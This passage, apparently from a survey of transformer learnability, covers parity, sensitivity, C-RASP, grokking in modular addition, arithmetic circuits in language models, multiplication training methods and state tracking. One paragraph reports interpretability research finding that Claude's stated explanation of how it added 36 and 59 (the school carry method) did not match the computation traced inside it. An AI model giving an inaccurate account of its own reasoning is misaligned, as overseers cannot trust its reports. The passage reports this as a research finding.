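Unusually, the network also needs the vector for each position to include the fraction i/n. This fraction depends on the length of the whole string, which isn't available in advance to a model that reads text from left to right. To give confident answers, the network needs layer normalization, a step in most transformers that rescales each vector by dividing it by √(variance + ε). With ε = 0, this step can magnify any difference, however small, to full size. Real software sets ε to a small positive number to avoid dividing by zero, so the confidence fades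 again on long strings.

Later constructions removed these requirements. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) give a four-layer transformer that computes parity with ordinary attention and no layer normalization. Its position vectors do not depend on the length of the string, and it still works when each position can see only earlier ones. They also prove that one layer is never enough, so the minimum is two. Trained transformers usually have more layers than this, so their failures on parity are hard to attribute to limited expressivity.

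### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers with the same layers, heads and position vectors as their own solution. None learned parity, and changing the settings did not help. To see why, they varied one weight in their solution, the one that computes k/n. As they moved it away from its correct value of 1, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have had little chance of returning to that value. For example, if a string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network calculates 501 instead of 500, flags the next position and gives the opposite answer.

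Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings has this fragility. They start from a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n. For majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are 1, it is about 25 when n is 1,000, because a single bit matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. For the function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

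Their theorem relates this number to sharpness, which measures how much the output changes when someone nudges all the weights slightly in a random direction. Let the answers be +1 and −1, and let sharpness be the average squared change in the output. However small the nudge, for long enough strings the sharpness is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n

minus a term that becomes negligible as the network's vectors get longer. For parity the ratio is 1, which is the sharpness of a network whose output has collapsed to 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority the ratio tends to zero as n grows, so the theorem puts no obstacle in the way. The reason lies in Hahn's earlier result. Since one bit barely affects the vectors inside the network, a network that computes parity has to magnify tiny differences, and a small change in the weights upsets them.

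Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points in weight space, and the loss rises steeply around them. Training with ordinary step sizes can easily skip over them. The theorem also explains why a network that has learned parity on short strings fails on longer ones. Its weights will be slightly off the exact solution, and however small the error, the answers become useless at some length.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with this explanation. They trained transformers on parity at fixed lengths from 4 to 30 bits and kept the runs that succeeded. Sharpness rose steadily with length, whereas for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In another experiment, they labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random and trained on 128, 256 or 512 of them. On the remaining strings, the networks' answers followed a less sensitive function than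 the true one. Transformers thus tend to fill gaps in their data with a function that depends less on individual bits, which suits parity especially badly because flipping any bit changes the answer.

A tendency toward flat solutions can also help. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, studied functions that combine the parities of small groups of bits. They constructed a fairly flat solution for these functions and proved that a learner will do well on new inputs if it fits the data with weights no larger and a loss no sharper than that solution's. With ten pairs among 20 bits, the guarantee becomes informative at 8,192 examples, less than 1% of the possible strings. It weakens quickly as the groups get larger. If the model may write down intermediate steps, parity becomes easy again, because each step depends on only a couple of bits.

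Hahn and Rofin's theorem does not cover one failure on very short strings. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on strings of eight bits, with 65,536 training examples. In five runs, the networks got between 49.7% and 59.1% of their training examples right. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so a small lookup table would have been enough. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real cause, and the failure to fit the training data shows that the obstacle is in learning. But the theorem concerns the limit of very long strings, and Hahn and Rofin's own networks sometimes learned parity on 30 bits. In those networks, unlike in Altabaa and colleagues', every position could see the whole string, and the training settings also differed. At short lengths, such details evidently matter more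 than the theorem can explain.

### Finding a hidden subset of the bits

Machine-learning theorists also use the name parity for a different task, in which the label of each string is the parity of the bits at a secret subset of d positions. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to work out which positions are in the subset.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed why gradient descent has trouble here. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings. A guess that is wrong about one position is therefore no better correlated with the labels than a guess that is wrong about all of them. They proved that at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient from one subset to another is at most

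G² / 2^d

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At d = 30 the divisor is about a billion, so the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is the right one. In their experiment, a network with one wide hidden layer made no progress beyond chance at around 30 bits, although some setting of its weights computes every one of these parities.

The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Each labelled string gives a linear equation about the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly once there are slightly more than d examples. Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, calls this kind of difficulty computational, as opposed to statistical difficulty, where there are too few examples to identify the answer.

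The gradient argument does not quite prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from gradients computed on individual random strings. The signal disappears only when the gradients are averaged over many strings or when noise hides it.

Gradient descent can learn parity when only a few positions count. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested parities of two, three or four hidden positions among as many as 30. Many kinds of network, including small transformers, found the positions within 100,000 steps. With k hidden positions among n, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, close to the theoretical minimum for methods that learn from noisy averages. The error typically stayed near chance for most of the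 training and then fell suddenly. The paper's analysis shows that the gradient gradually strengthens the weights for the right positions long before the error falls. A blind search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of the networks did in a million runs.

People often cite the two arguments together, although they apply to different tasks:

| Task | Sharp solutions (transformers, long inputs) | Weak gradient signal (any network) |
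|---|---|---|
| Parity of all n bits | Yes, sensitivity is n | No, there is only one candidate function |
| Parity of a random subset of any size | Yes, sensitivity is about n/2 | Yes, the signal shrinks as 1/2^n |
| Parity of k hidden bits, k small | No, sensitivity is k | Partly, learning takes a number of steps that grows rapidly with k |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that their task is difficult because the subset is chosen at random, and that a suitable recurrent network can solve parity over all the bits.

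### RASP-L and C-RASP

Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers only functions of random bits. For a wider range of tasks, researchers have tried to predict what transformers will learn by writing each task's rule in a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that transformers perform easily. The original language, RASP, is too permissive for this purpose, because parity is easy to write in it but transformers rarely learn parity. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed a restricted version, RASP-L, and conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task. They suggested that parity may have no such program, but Hahn and Rofin caution that what RASP-L can express is not well understood.

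C-RASP has a precise definition. A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and whole-number counts at every position. It can test which symbol a position holds, combine true-or-false values with AND and NOT, and add, subtract or compare counts. To move information between positions it has just one instruction, which counts the positions so far at which some condition holds. Checking that round brackets match takes five lines:

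- opens(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold "("
- closes(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold ")"
- bad(i) = closes(i) is greater than opens(i)
- faults(i) = the number of positions up to i at which bad is true
- accept if, at the last position, faults is 0 and opens equals closes

The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, but at its third position `closes` is 2 and `opens` is 1, so the program rejects it. The same five lines work at every length. They translate directly into a transformer, because attention with equal weights gives the fraction of earlier positions that satisfy a condition, and comparing two such fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts. Parity has no C-RASP program. A program can compare two counts, but no instruction gives the remainder after division by 2.

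*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found in experiments that whether a task had a C-RASP program was a good predictor of whether a trained transformer would extend it to longer inputs, and a better one than membership in AC0. All the pattern-recognition tasks in the paper's benchmark are in TC0, and some transformer can express each of them, so neither fact helps to predict which ones will generalize.

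### A test of seven theories

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues published a broader comparison. They collected 19 tasks and worked out for each whether seven theories predict it to be easy or hard for transformers. Apart from AC0, TC0, C-RASP and sensitivity, the theories were:

- Star-free, which covers patterns that a machine with finite memory can recognise without counting in cycles.
- MPC, which treats positions as computers that exchange limited messages in rounds.
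- BAPO, which asks how much information has to pass from the earlier part of an input to the later part.

They then ran three kinds of test. Small transformers trained on inputs of one size had to solve new inputs of the same size, up to 256. Others trained on sizes 8 to 32 and had to generalize to 256, and here Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. Finally, five large language models had to answer without written reasoning. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% or more, after a correction for guessing. The table shows how many predictions were right:

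| Theory | Same length | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Every task is hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

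C-RASP did best of the theories that cover all the tasks. The last row is not one of the seven theories but a baseline that predicts every task is hard. Most of the tasks turned out to be hard, so this prediction alone scores well. C-RASP beats the baseline on both tests of small transformers, though only modestly on longer inputs, and loses to it on language models. The language models failed on majority at larger sizes, although small transformers learn that task easily, so their results depend on more than the architecture.

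C-RASP wrongly classed one-hop induction as hard. In this task, the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came after it. C-RASP can only count, whereas real attention can look for a position by its content. Small transformers learned the task and extended it to longer inputs in 5 of the 27 combinations. C-RASP correctly predicted that some transformer would generalize on matching brackets of unlimited depth, but this happened in only one of the 27 combinations, and in only one of five runs there.

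TC0 and MPC had the opposite weakness and predicted that 17 of the 19 tasks would be easy. Across all the theories, predictions of "hard" were far more reliable than predictions of "easy", as expected if expressivity is necessary but not sufficient for learning. For example, every theory predicts that the parity of a few hidden bits is easy. Small transformers did learn it, but at each size from 64 bits upwards, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

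### How many examples a rule needs

Most of these theories describe what a transformer can express but don't address learning. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) begins to connect the two by converting a C-RASP program into a bound on the number of examples needed for learning.

They imagine a learner that picks all its weights at random, checks them against the training data, and starts again unless every answer is right. A short program fits into a narrow transformer, and a wide transformer can contain the narrow one if M of its weights take particular values that keep the rest from interfering. If each weight has Q possible values, a random guess satisfies these conditions with a probability of at least 1/Q^M. The more likely a random guess is to contain the right rule, the fewer examples it takes to weed out the wrong ones. To get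 the error rate below ε with high probability, the learner needs about

(M × log Q) / ε

examples. For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to L × d, where L is the number of layers and d the length of the vectors. Simply counting all the weights would give L × d². With vectors of 4,096 entries, the new bound is therefore better by a factor in the thousands, before allowing for the size of the program.

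The bound gives no estimate for parity because parity has no C-RASP program. For matching brackets, it covers only the number of examples needed, and a learner that guessed its weights at random would also need an astronomical number of attempts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues chose this learner because its success depends on how much of the weight space good solutions occupy. Some researchers think this also explains much of the success of ordinary training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody has yet proved a comparable bound for C-RASP programs under gradient descent.

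## Arithmetic: general rules found inside fixed-depth networks, and where they stop

Training usually fails to find a solution to parity, even though the weights could represent one. It does find a general rule for modular addition, a closely related task, and researchers have reconstructed most of that rule from the weights. In modular addition, a count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Parity is addition modulo 2, applied to a long string of bits instead of two numbers.

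### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The input has three tokens, which are the two numbers and an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own token, so the input contains no digits and nothing to indicate that 57 comes after 56. Of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113), they used 30%, about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing.

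The trained network represents each number as an angle. Pick a whole number k, and let the number a stand for k × a/113 of a full turn. Adding two angles then adds the two numbers modulo 113, because complete turns make no difference. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For k = 14, the sum 70 + 60, which is 130 or 17 modulo 113, works like this:

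1. The first step, which turns tokens into vectors, gives 70 an angle of 980/113 turns. Without the complete turns, this is 76/113. The number 60 gets 840/113 turns, or 49/113. The vectors contain the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Attention and the feed-forward part combine the two angles x and y with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The combined angle is 125/113 turns, or 12/113.
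3. The last step compares this angle with the angle z of every possible answer by computing cos(x + y − z). The answer 17 has an angle of 238/113 turns, which is also 12/113, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

One value of k does not give a clear answer. The number 25 has an angle of 11/113, so close to the right one that its cosine is 0.998. At k = 35, however, 25 is nearly opposite 17 on the circle, and its cosine is −0.99. If all five values of k count equally, 17 scores a total of 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

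Nanda and colleagues found unusually strong evidence that the network uses the regular patterns in its weights to compute the answer. They removed parts of the calculation and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five improved them, cutting the loss (the measure of error in training) by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas in sines and cosines, and the accuracy did not change.

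### The delayed jump in test accuracy

The network memorised the training answers before it learned this rule. Early in training, it got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, so they could measure how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network relied on memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually switched to the angle method on the training pairs, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy jumped in a final phase, when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rule. As in Barak and colleagues' work on hidden parities, the sudden improvement followed a long period of gradual change.

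The likely cause is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The angle method works with smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never switched from memorising to the general rule. With enough training data, they learned the rule without a separate period of memorising.

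This network has roughly 226,000 weights, more than enough to store a table with 12,769 entries. The network could therefore express either the table or the general rule, and the training method determined which one remained. The trained network was right on almost 9,000 pairs it had never seen, which a table of memorised training answers could not do. Its rule works only for inputs of one fixed size, like the carry-lookahead circuit for 8-bit numbers. Adding modulo 127 would take different angles and more training.

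Other networks learn different rules for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms. The angle method is called Clock, and one alternative is called Pizza. High accuracy on unseen pairs is therefore good evidence that a network has learned some rule, but it does not show which one.

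### Two-digit sums in large language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, using weights that also hold everything else it has learned. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock method in three models with six to eight billion weights. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 6.9B 77.2%.

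In all three models, a number's vector combined a position along a straight line with angles on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10, the number 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. Adding these gives 15/10 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 5/10, so the last digit of the sum is 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum is at 95/100 of a turn, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circles with shorter periods correct this error.

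To check that GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with a helix calculated for the right one. At the best layer, this restored the right answer's score by 86% as much as inserting the model's own vector for the right number did. The figure for a polynomial with the same number of terms was 37%. Attention brings the two numbers together mostly in layers 9 to 14, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how those middle layers combine the two angles, which is the central step of the Clock method, so the evidence for that method is incomplete.

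Anthropic traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. They train a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, built from features that each tend to respond to one recognisable property of the text, and then trace which features influence which others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude with 30 million features and found two paths running in parallel:

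- The approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "the sum is near 92".
- The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "the sum ends in 5".

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gets the tens digit right without passing a carry. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate picks the right one as long as it is off by less than 5. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method, including the carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced that conversation too and found the same two paths, so Claude's explanation did not match its calculation.

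The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Using one procedure for many purposes takes up less of the model's capacity than a separate adder for each would.

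Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how a journal reference leads the model to add.

### Whether partial rules make a general procedure

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the same three models that Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and together push the output toward the right answer. They called this a "bag of heuristics" and argued that the models have no real algorithm for arithmetic.

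Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same mechanism. A carry-lookahead circuit is also a collection of parts that each handle one condition, and it adds by a general rule. The test is whether there is a reason the parts cover every case, and whether they need far less storage than a list of the answers. Claude's two paths pass this test for two-digit numbers, because a table of 100 last-digit combinations and an estimate accurate to within 5 are enough for all 10,000 sums. GPT-J's errors on a fifth of the sums could mean that it has a rule but runs it imprecisely.

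Longer numbers are a harder test because, if the sum has ten digits, an estimate accurate to within 5 has to be right to about one part in two billion. A network could instead estimate separately, for each digit, whether the digits to its right produce a carry. This is easy for 2,100 + 3,400 but hard for 4,499 + 5,500, which falls one short of 10,000. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all less accurate at adding two numbers when the numbers were longer. Between 63% and 92% of their errors came either from lining up the digits wrongly or from a wrong carry in a borderline case, where two digits add up to 9 or 10. Borderline errors are what one would expect from a collection of estimates, since an exact carry rule would have no particular trouble with borderline cases.

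### Why multiplication is harder

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. If the digits of a and b are numbered from the right, starting at 0, the total for column k is the sum of the products a_i × b_j for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of this total is digit k of the answer, and the rest is the carry into the next column.

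For 34 × 12, column 0 is 4 × 2 = 8. Column 1 is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 is 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. For two four-digit numbers, the last digit of the answer depends on one product of digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten, and the carries can be as large as 35.

The outermost digits of a product are easier than the middle ones. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate usually gives the first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to multiply 40-digit numbers by a single digit and found that they learned the digits of the answer from both ends towards the middle, whatever order they had to write them in. This is another combination of an approximate path and a last-digit path, neither of which gives the middle digits.

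### The failures of 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59% of the time. They suspected that the models had seen too few examples, so they listed every multiplication of up to 3 × 3 or 4 × 2 digits, set aside a fifth, and trained GPT-3 further (fine-tuned it) on the rest. With about 1.8 million examples, GPT-3 became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out the intermediate steps.

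Dziri and colleagues also tried to induce grokking by training GPT-3 for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. Its performance on larger problems did not improve late in training. They concluded that transformers solve such problems by matching pieces of them to pieces seen in training, without developing systematic skills.

The model's failure on larger numbers is solid evidence that it hadn't learned a rule that works at every length, but much weaker evidence about how it solved problems of the sizes it had trained on. It got nearly all the held-back problems of those sizes right, though they had many close neighbours in the training data, so it could have solved them by matching pieces of problems it had seen. In Nanda and colleagues' network, accuracy on held-back problems jumped only after about 10,000 passes over a tiny dataset, so 60 passes are too few to rule out a later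 jump. Dziri and colleagues add that training for that long would be too inefficient to be useful.

In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) argued more broadly that a calculator contains an algorithm, whereas a language model generalizes by similarity to its training examples and "never induces such an algorithm". His example was MathGLM, a language model with two billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, and did steadily worse on longer numbers. Marcus pointed out that a pocket calculator gets 100% with no training.

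Declining accuracy alone does not support that conclusion. The product of two five-digit numbers has up to ten digits. A model that follows the right procedure but has an independent 1.6% chance of getting each digit wrong would get about 85% of ten-digit products right, and fewer as the numbers get longer. The word "never" also extends the claim from MathGLM to anything training could achieve, and experiments soon contradicted that broader claim.

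### Gradually removing the written steps

Models learn multiplication easily if they may write out the intermediate products, because each pass then performs only a small calculation. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to write all the steps and then the answer. They then deleted the first token of the steps from the training examples and continued training, then deleted the second, and so on until only the question and the answer were left. At each stage, the model had to do slightly more of the calculation internally.

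Sudden changes in the training examples made the process unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset part of the training software's memory after each deletion, and occasionally removed a few extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage. They used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million weights and 12 layers. For comparison they also tested GPT-4, giving it worked examples in the prompt but no extra training:

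| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, steps written out | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, and the training set had 808,000 examples, about one for every trillion pairs. The model could not have scored 99% by memorising, and it is hard to see how it could have done so by relying on similarity to particular examples. This small model had therefore learned a general procedure for numbers of that length.

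The model still used a separate forward pass for each digit of the answer, starting with the last digit. This helped somewhat, because later passes could use the digits already written and the vectors stored at earlier positions. But the answer's digits do not include the carries, so the model had to work those out internally.

The method reached its limit at 11 × 11 digits, where GPT-2 Small still needed some of its written steps. With those steps left in, it scored over 70% and ran four times as fast as with all of them. Results were also weaker on school word problems, where the steps differ from one problem to the next. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 51% of these with the steps removed, compared with 38% when trained on answers only and 68% with written steps.

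### Why ordinary training fails

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, made the comparison cleaner by using a much smaller network with no earlier training. It had two layers, each with four attention heads, and learned from 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about 0.1% of all such pairs. The results for the same architecture were:

- Trained on answers only, it got fewer than 1% of the products right, even after 60 passes through the data.
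- With written steps that they gradually removed over 13 passes, it got 100% right.
- With an extra training signal but no written steps, it got 99% right.

A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, trained on answers only, also stayed at about 1%.

The network trained only on answers got about 81% of the individual digits right, well above chance. It learned the first digit and the last two quickly, and the third digit from the right later. The four digits in between never improved. To see why, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In this network, the middle digits of the output did not respond to all the input digits they should depend on.

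The successful network divides the work between its two layers. Attention in the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. Attention in the second layer collects the products used to compute a particular digit of the answer. For the third digit from the right, for example, it retrieves a_2 × b_0, a_1 × b_1 and a_0 × b_2, along with the products that determine the carry. This network also represents digits with sines and cosines, like the networks that learned modular addition.

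Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck at a local optimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change increases the error, even though much better settings exist. To test this, they added the extra signal, which rewards the network for predicting the running total in each column. That total determines both the digit and the carry, and adding the signal was enough for the network to learn the middle digits.

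The successful weights fit into the same two layers, so the architecture can express four-digit multiplication, and the failure was not one of expressivity. Training on answers alone did not find those weights. The university's press office blurs this point in its UChicago News summary, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, by writing that a model gets stuck "without an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information", even though the failing model had that architecture.

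A plausible reason for the local optimum is that partial progress barely improves the network's predictions. If a network has found nine of the ten products that a digit depends on, the missing one still leaves that digit very uncertain, so training gets only a faint signal from the nine. The parity of a hidden subset of bits is hard to learn for a similar reason. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that gradually removing the chain-of-thought steps can overcome this difficulty for parity, because each stage of training has to learn only one level of a tree of small parities. In an experiment, a four-layer transformer trained this way learned the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 30. The proof fixes some parts of the network in advance, so it does not cover ordinary training.

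### Success without worked steps

A defender of Marcus could object that these methods give the network the algorithm. The written steps spell out long multiplication, and a person had to identify even the running total as useful. On this view, the networks can store an algorithm but have not discovered one from examples.

The objection applies to Deng's and Bai's experiments, but not to a later one. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a transformer with six layers and 4.8 million weights on a million four-digit multiplications, with answers but no intermediate steps. It got 1% right with the numbers written in the usual way, but three training runs with a space between the digits reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The networks wrote the leading digit of the answer first, even though it is at the far end of the chain of carries.

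In the best network, the vector at the space before each digit contained the carry into that column, encoded as an angle on a ring. Satariyan and colleagues tested this on pairs of problems that had the same products in a column but different carries into it. They copied the vector at the space from one problem into the other before the last layer, and for one middle column, the digit changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. The test can't rule out that the vector holds the column's total instead of the carry alone. Either quantity is an intermediate result of long multiplication that appeared in no training example.

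Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space helps by giving the network a separate position for predicting the next digit. Without it, the vector at each digit of the answer has to both represent that digit and predict the next one. But the spaces also add positions, which allow more parallel computation, so the cause is not settled. Satariyan and colleagues trained on the version without spaces only once, and they deliberately included many problems with a lot of carries. Still, changing the format worked where using six times as many layers had failed in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

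Almost all the remaining errors were off by one in the middle digits, as they would be if the network got a carry slightly wrong. With written steps, the same kind of network reached 100%. Marcus was therefore wrong that training never produces an algorithm for multiplication. His complaint is still partly right, because each of these networks learned arithmetic on numbers of one fixed length, and none of the experiments showed a network handling longer numbers as a calculator's algorithm can.

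### Current models

Recent commercial models multiply much better than those of 2023. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly answered all 35 questions, which were seven products asked five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The largest product is well known, so a model could have memorised it, but the set also includes less famous ones such as 1,234,567 × 8,901,234. A perfect score is little evidence of what a model can compute in a single forward pass unless it has to answer without first writing anything.

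In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak gave models the same multiplication problems as numerals, number words, images and sound. The models could read or hear the numbers accurately but still failed at exact multiplication of long numbers, so the difficulty lies in the calculation rather than in perception.

Models have improved more slowly at answering without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 45% of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon of models that answer without written reasoning has doubled roughly once a year, about half as fast as an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Redwood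 Research attributes most of the improvement since then to written reasoning.

Writing out intermediate steps helps only if each step is small enough for the network to do in one pass. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained very small models to split a multiplication into simple products and then add them all at once. For 983 × 43, one model correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. These add up to 42,269, but the model gave 43,992. Models trained this way got none of their multi-digit multiplications right, because the format left the longest chain of carries to a single step.

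## Tracking a changing state: shortcuts, depth and other architectures

Long multiplication involves a carry that is updated at each column and used in the next. Following a chess game from a list of moves also requires updating information at each step, as does working out a variable's value after a series of assignments. Researchers call such tasks state tracking and often study them with a version of the shell game. Five cups are at positions 1 to 5, with a coin under one of them, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The network reads the list of swaps and has to say where the coin ends up.

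Following the coin takes one step per swap, so 16 swaps take 16 steps in a row. A network can do it in four rounds, because it can combine swaps without knowing where the coin is. Suppose that the first swap exchanges the cups at positions 1 and 2, and the next one exchanges those at 2 and 3. The cup that started at position 1 ends at 3, the cup from 2 ends at 1, and the cup from 3 ends at 2. The two swaps together amount to a single rearrangement,

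(3, 1, 2, 4, 5)

in which the first number is the new position of the cup from position 1, the second is that of the cup from position 2, and so on. If the next two swaps exchange 3 with 4 and 1 with 5, they amount to (5, 2, 4, 3, 1). To combine the two lists, the network looks up each number of the first list in the second. The cup from position 1 goes to 3, for example, and the second list sends 3 to 4. Doing this for all five cups gives (4, 5, 2, 3, 1), the effect of all four swaps.

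The first round turns 16 swaps into 8 rearrangements, and the later rounds leave 4, then 2, then 1. The combinations within a round don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Later rounds are no harder than the first, because a rearrangement of five cups is always a list of five numbers, no matter how many swaps it combines. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. The depth needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. A model with 61 layers, such as DeepSeek-V3, has enough depth to track a million swaps in one forward pass even if every round takes three layers.

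### Machines that need even less depth

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that the same method works for every machine with a finite list of states. Such a machine moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule,

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

where q_t is the state after step t and σ_t is the input at that step. Each input defines a function from old states to new ones, and the network can combine these functions in pairs, as it does with swaps. For T inputs, the number of layers is proportional to log T. Liu and colleagues count a solution as a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they look only for shortcuts of moderate width, which excludes lookup tables.

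For many machines the depth doesn't have to grow with T at all, and a game with three cups shows how this is possible. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2. Swapping the cups at positions a and b moves a coin from position x to a + b − x, where the arithmetic is modulo 3. If a + b has the values c_1, c_2, ..., c_T for the successive swaps, the coin ends at

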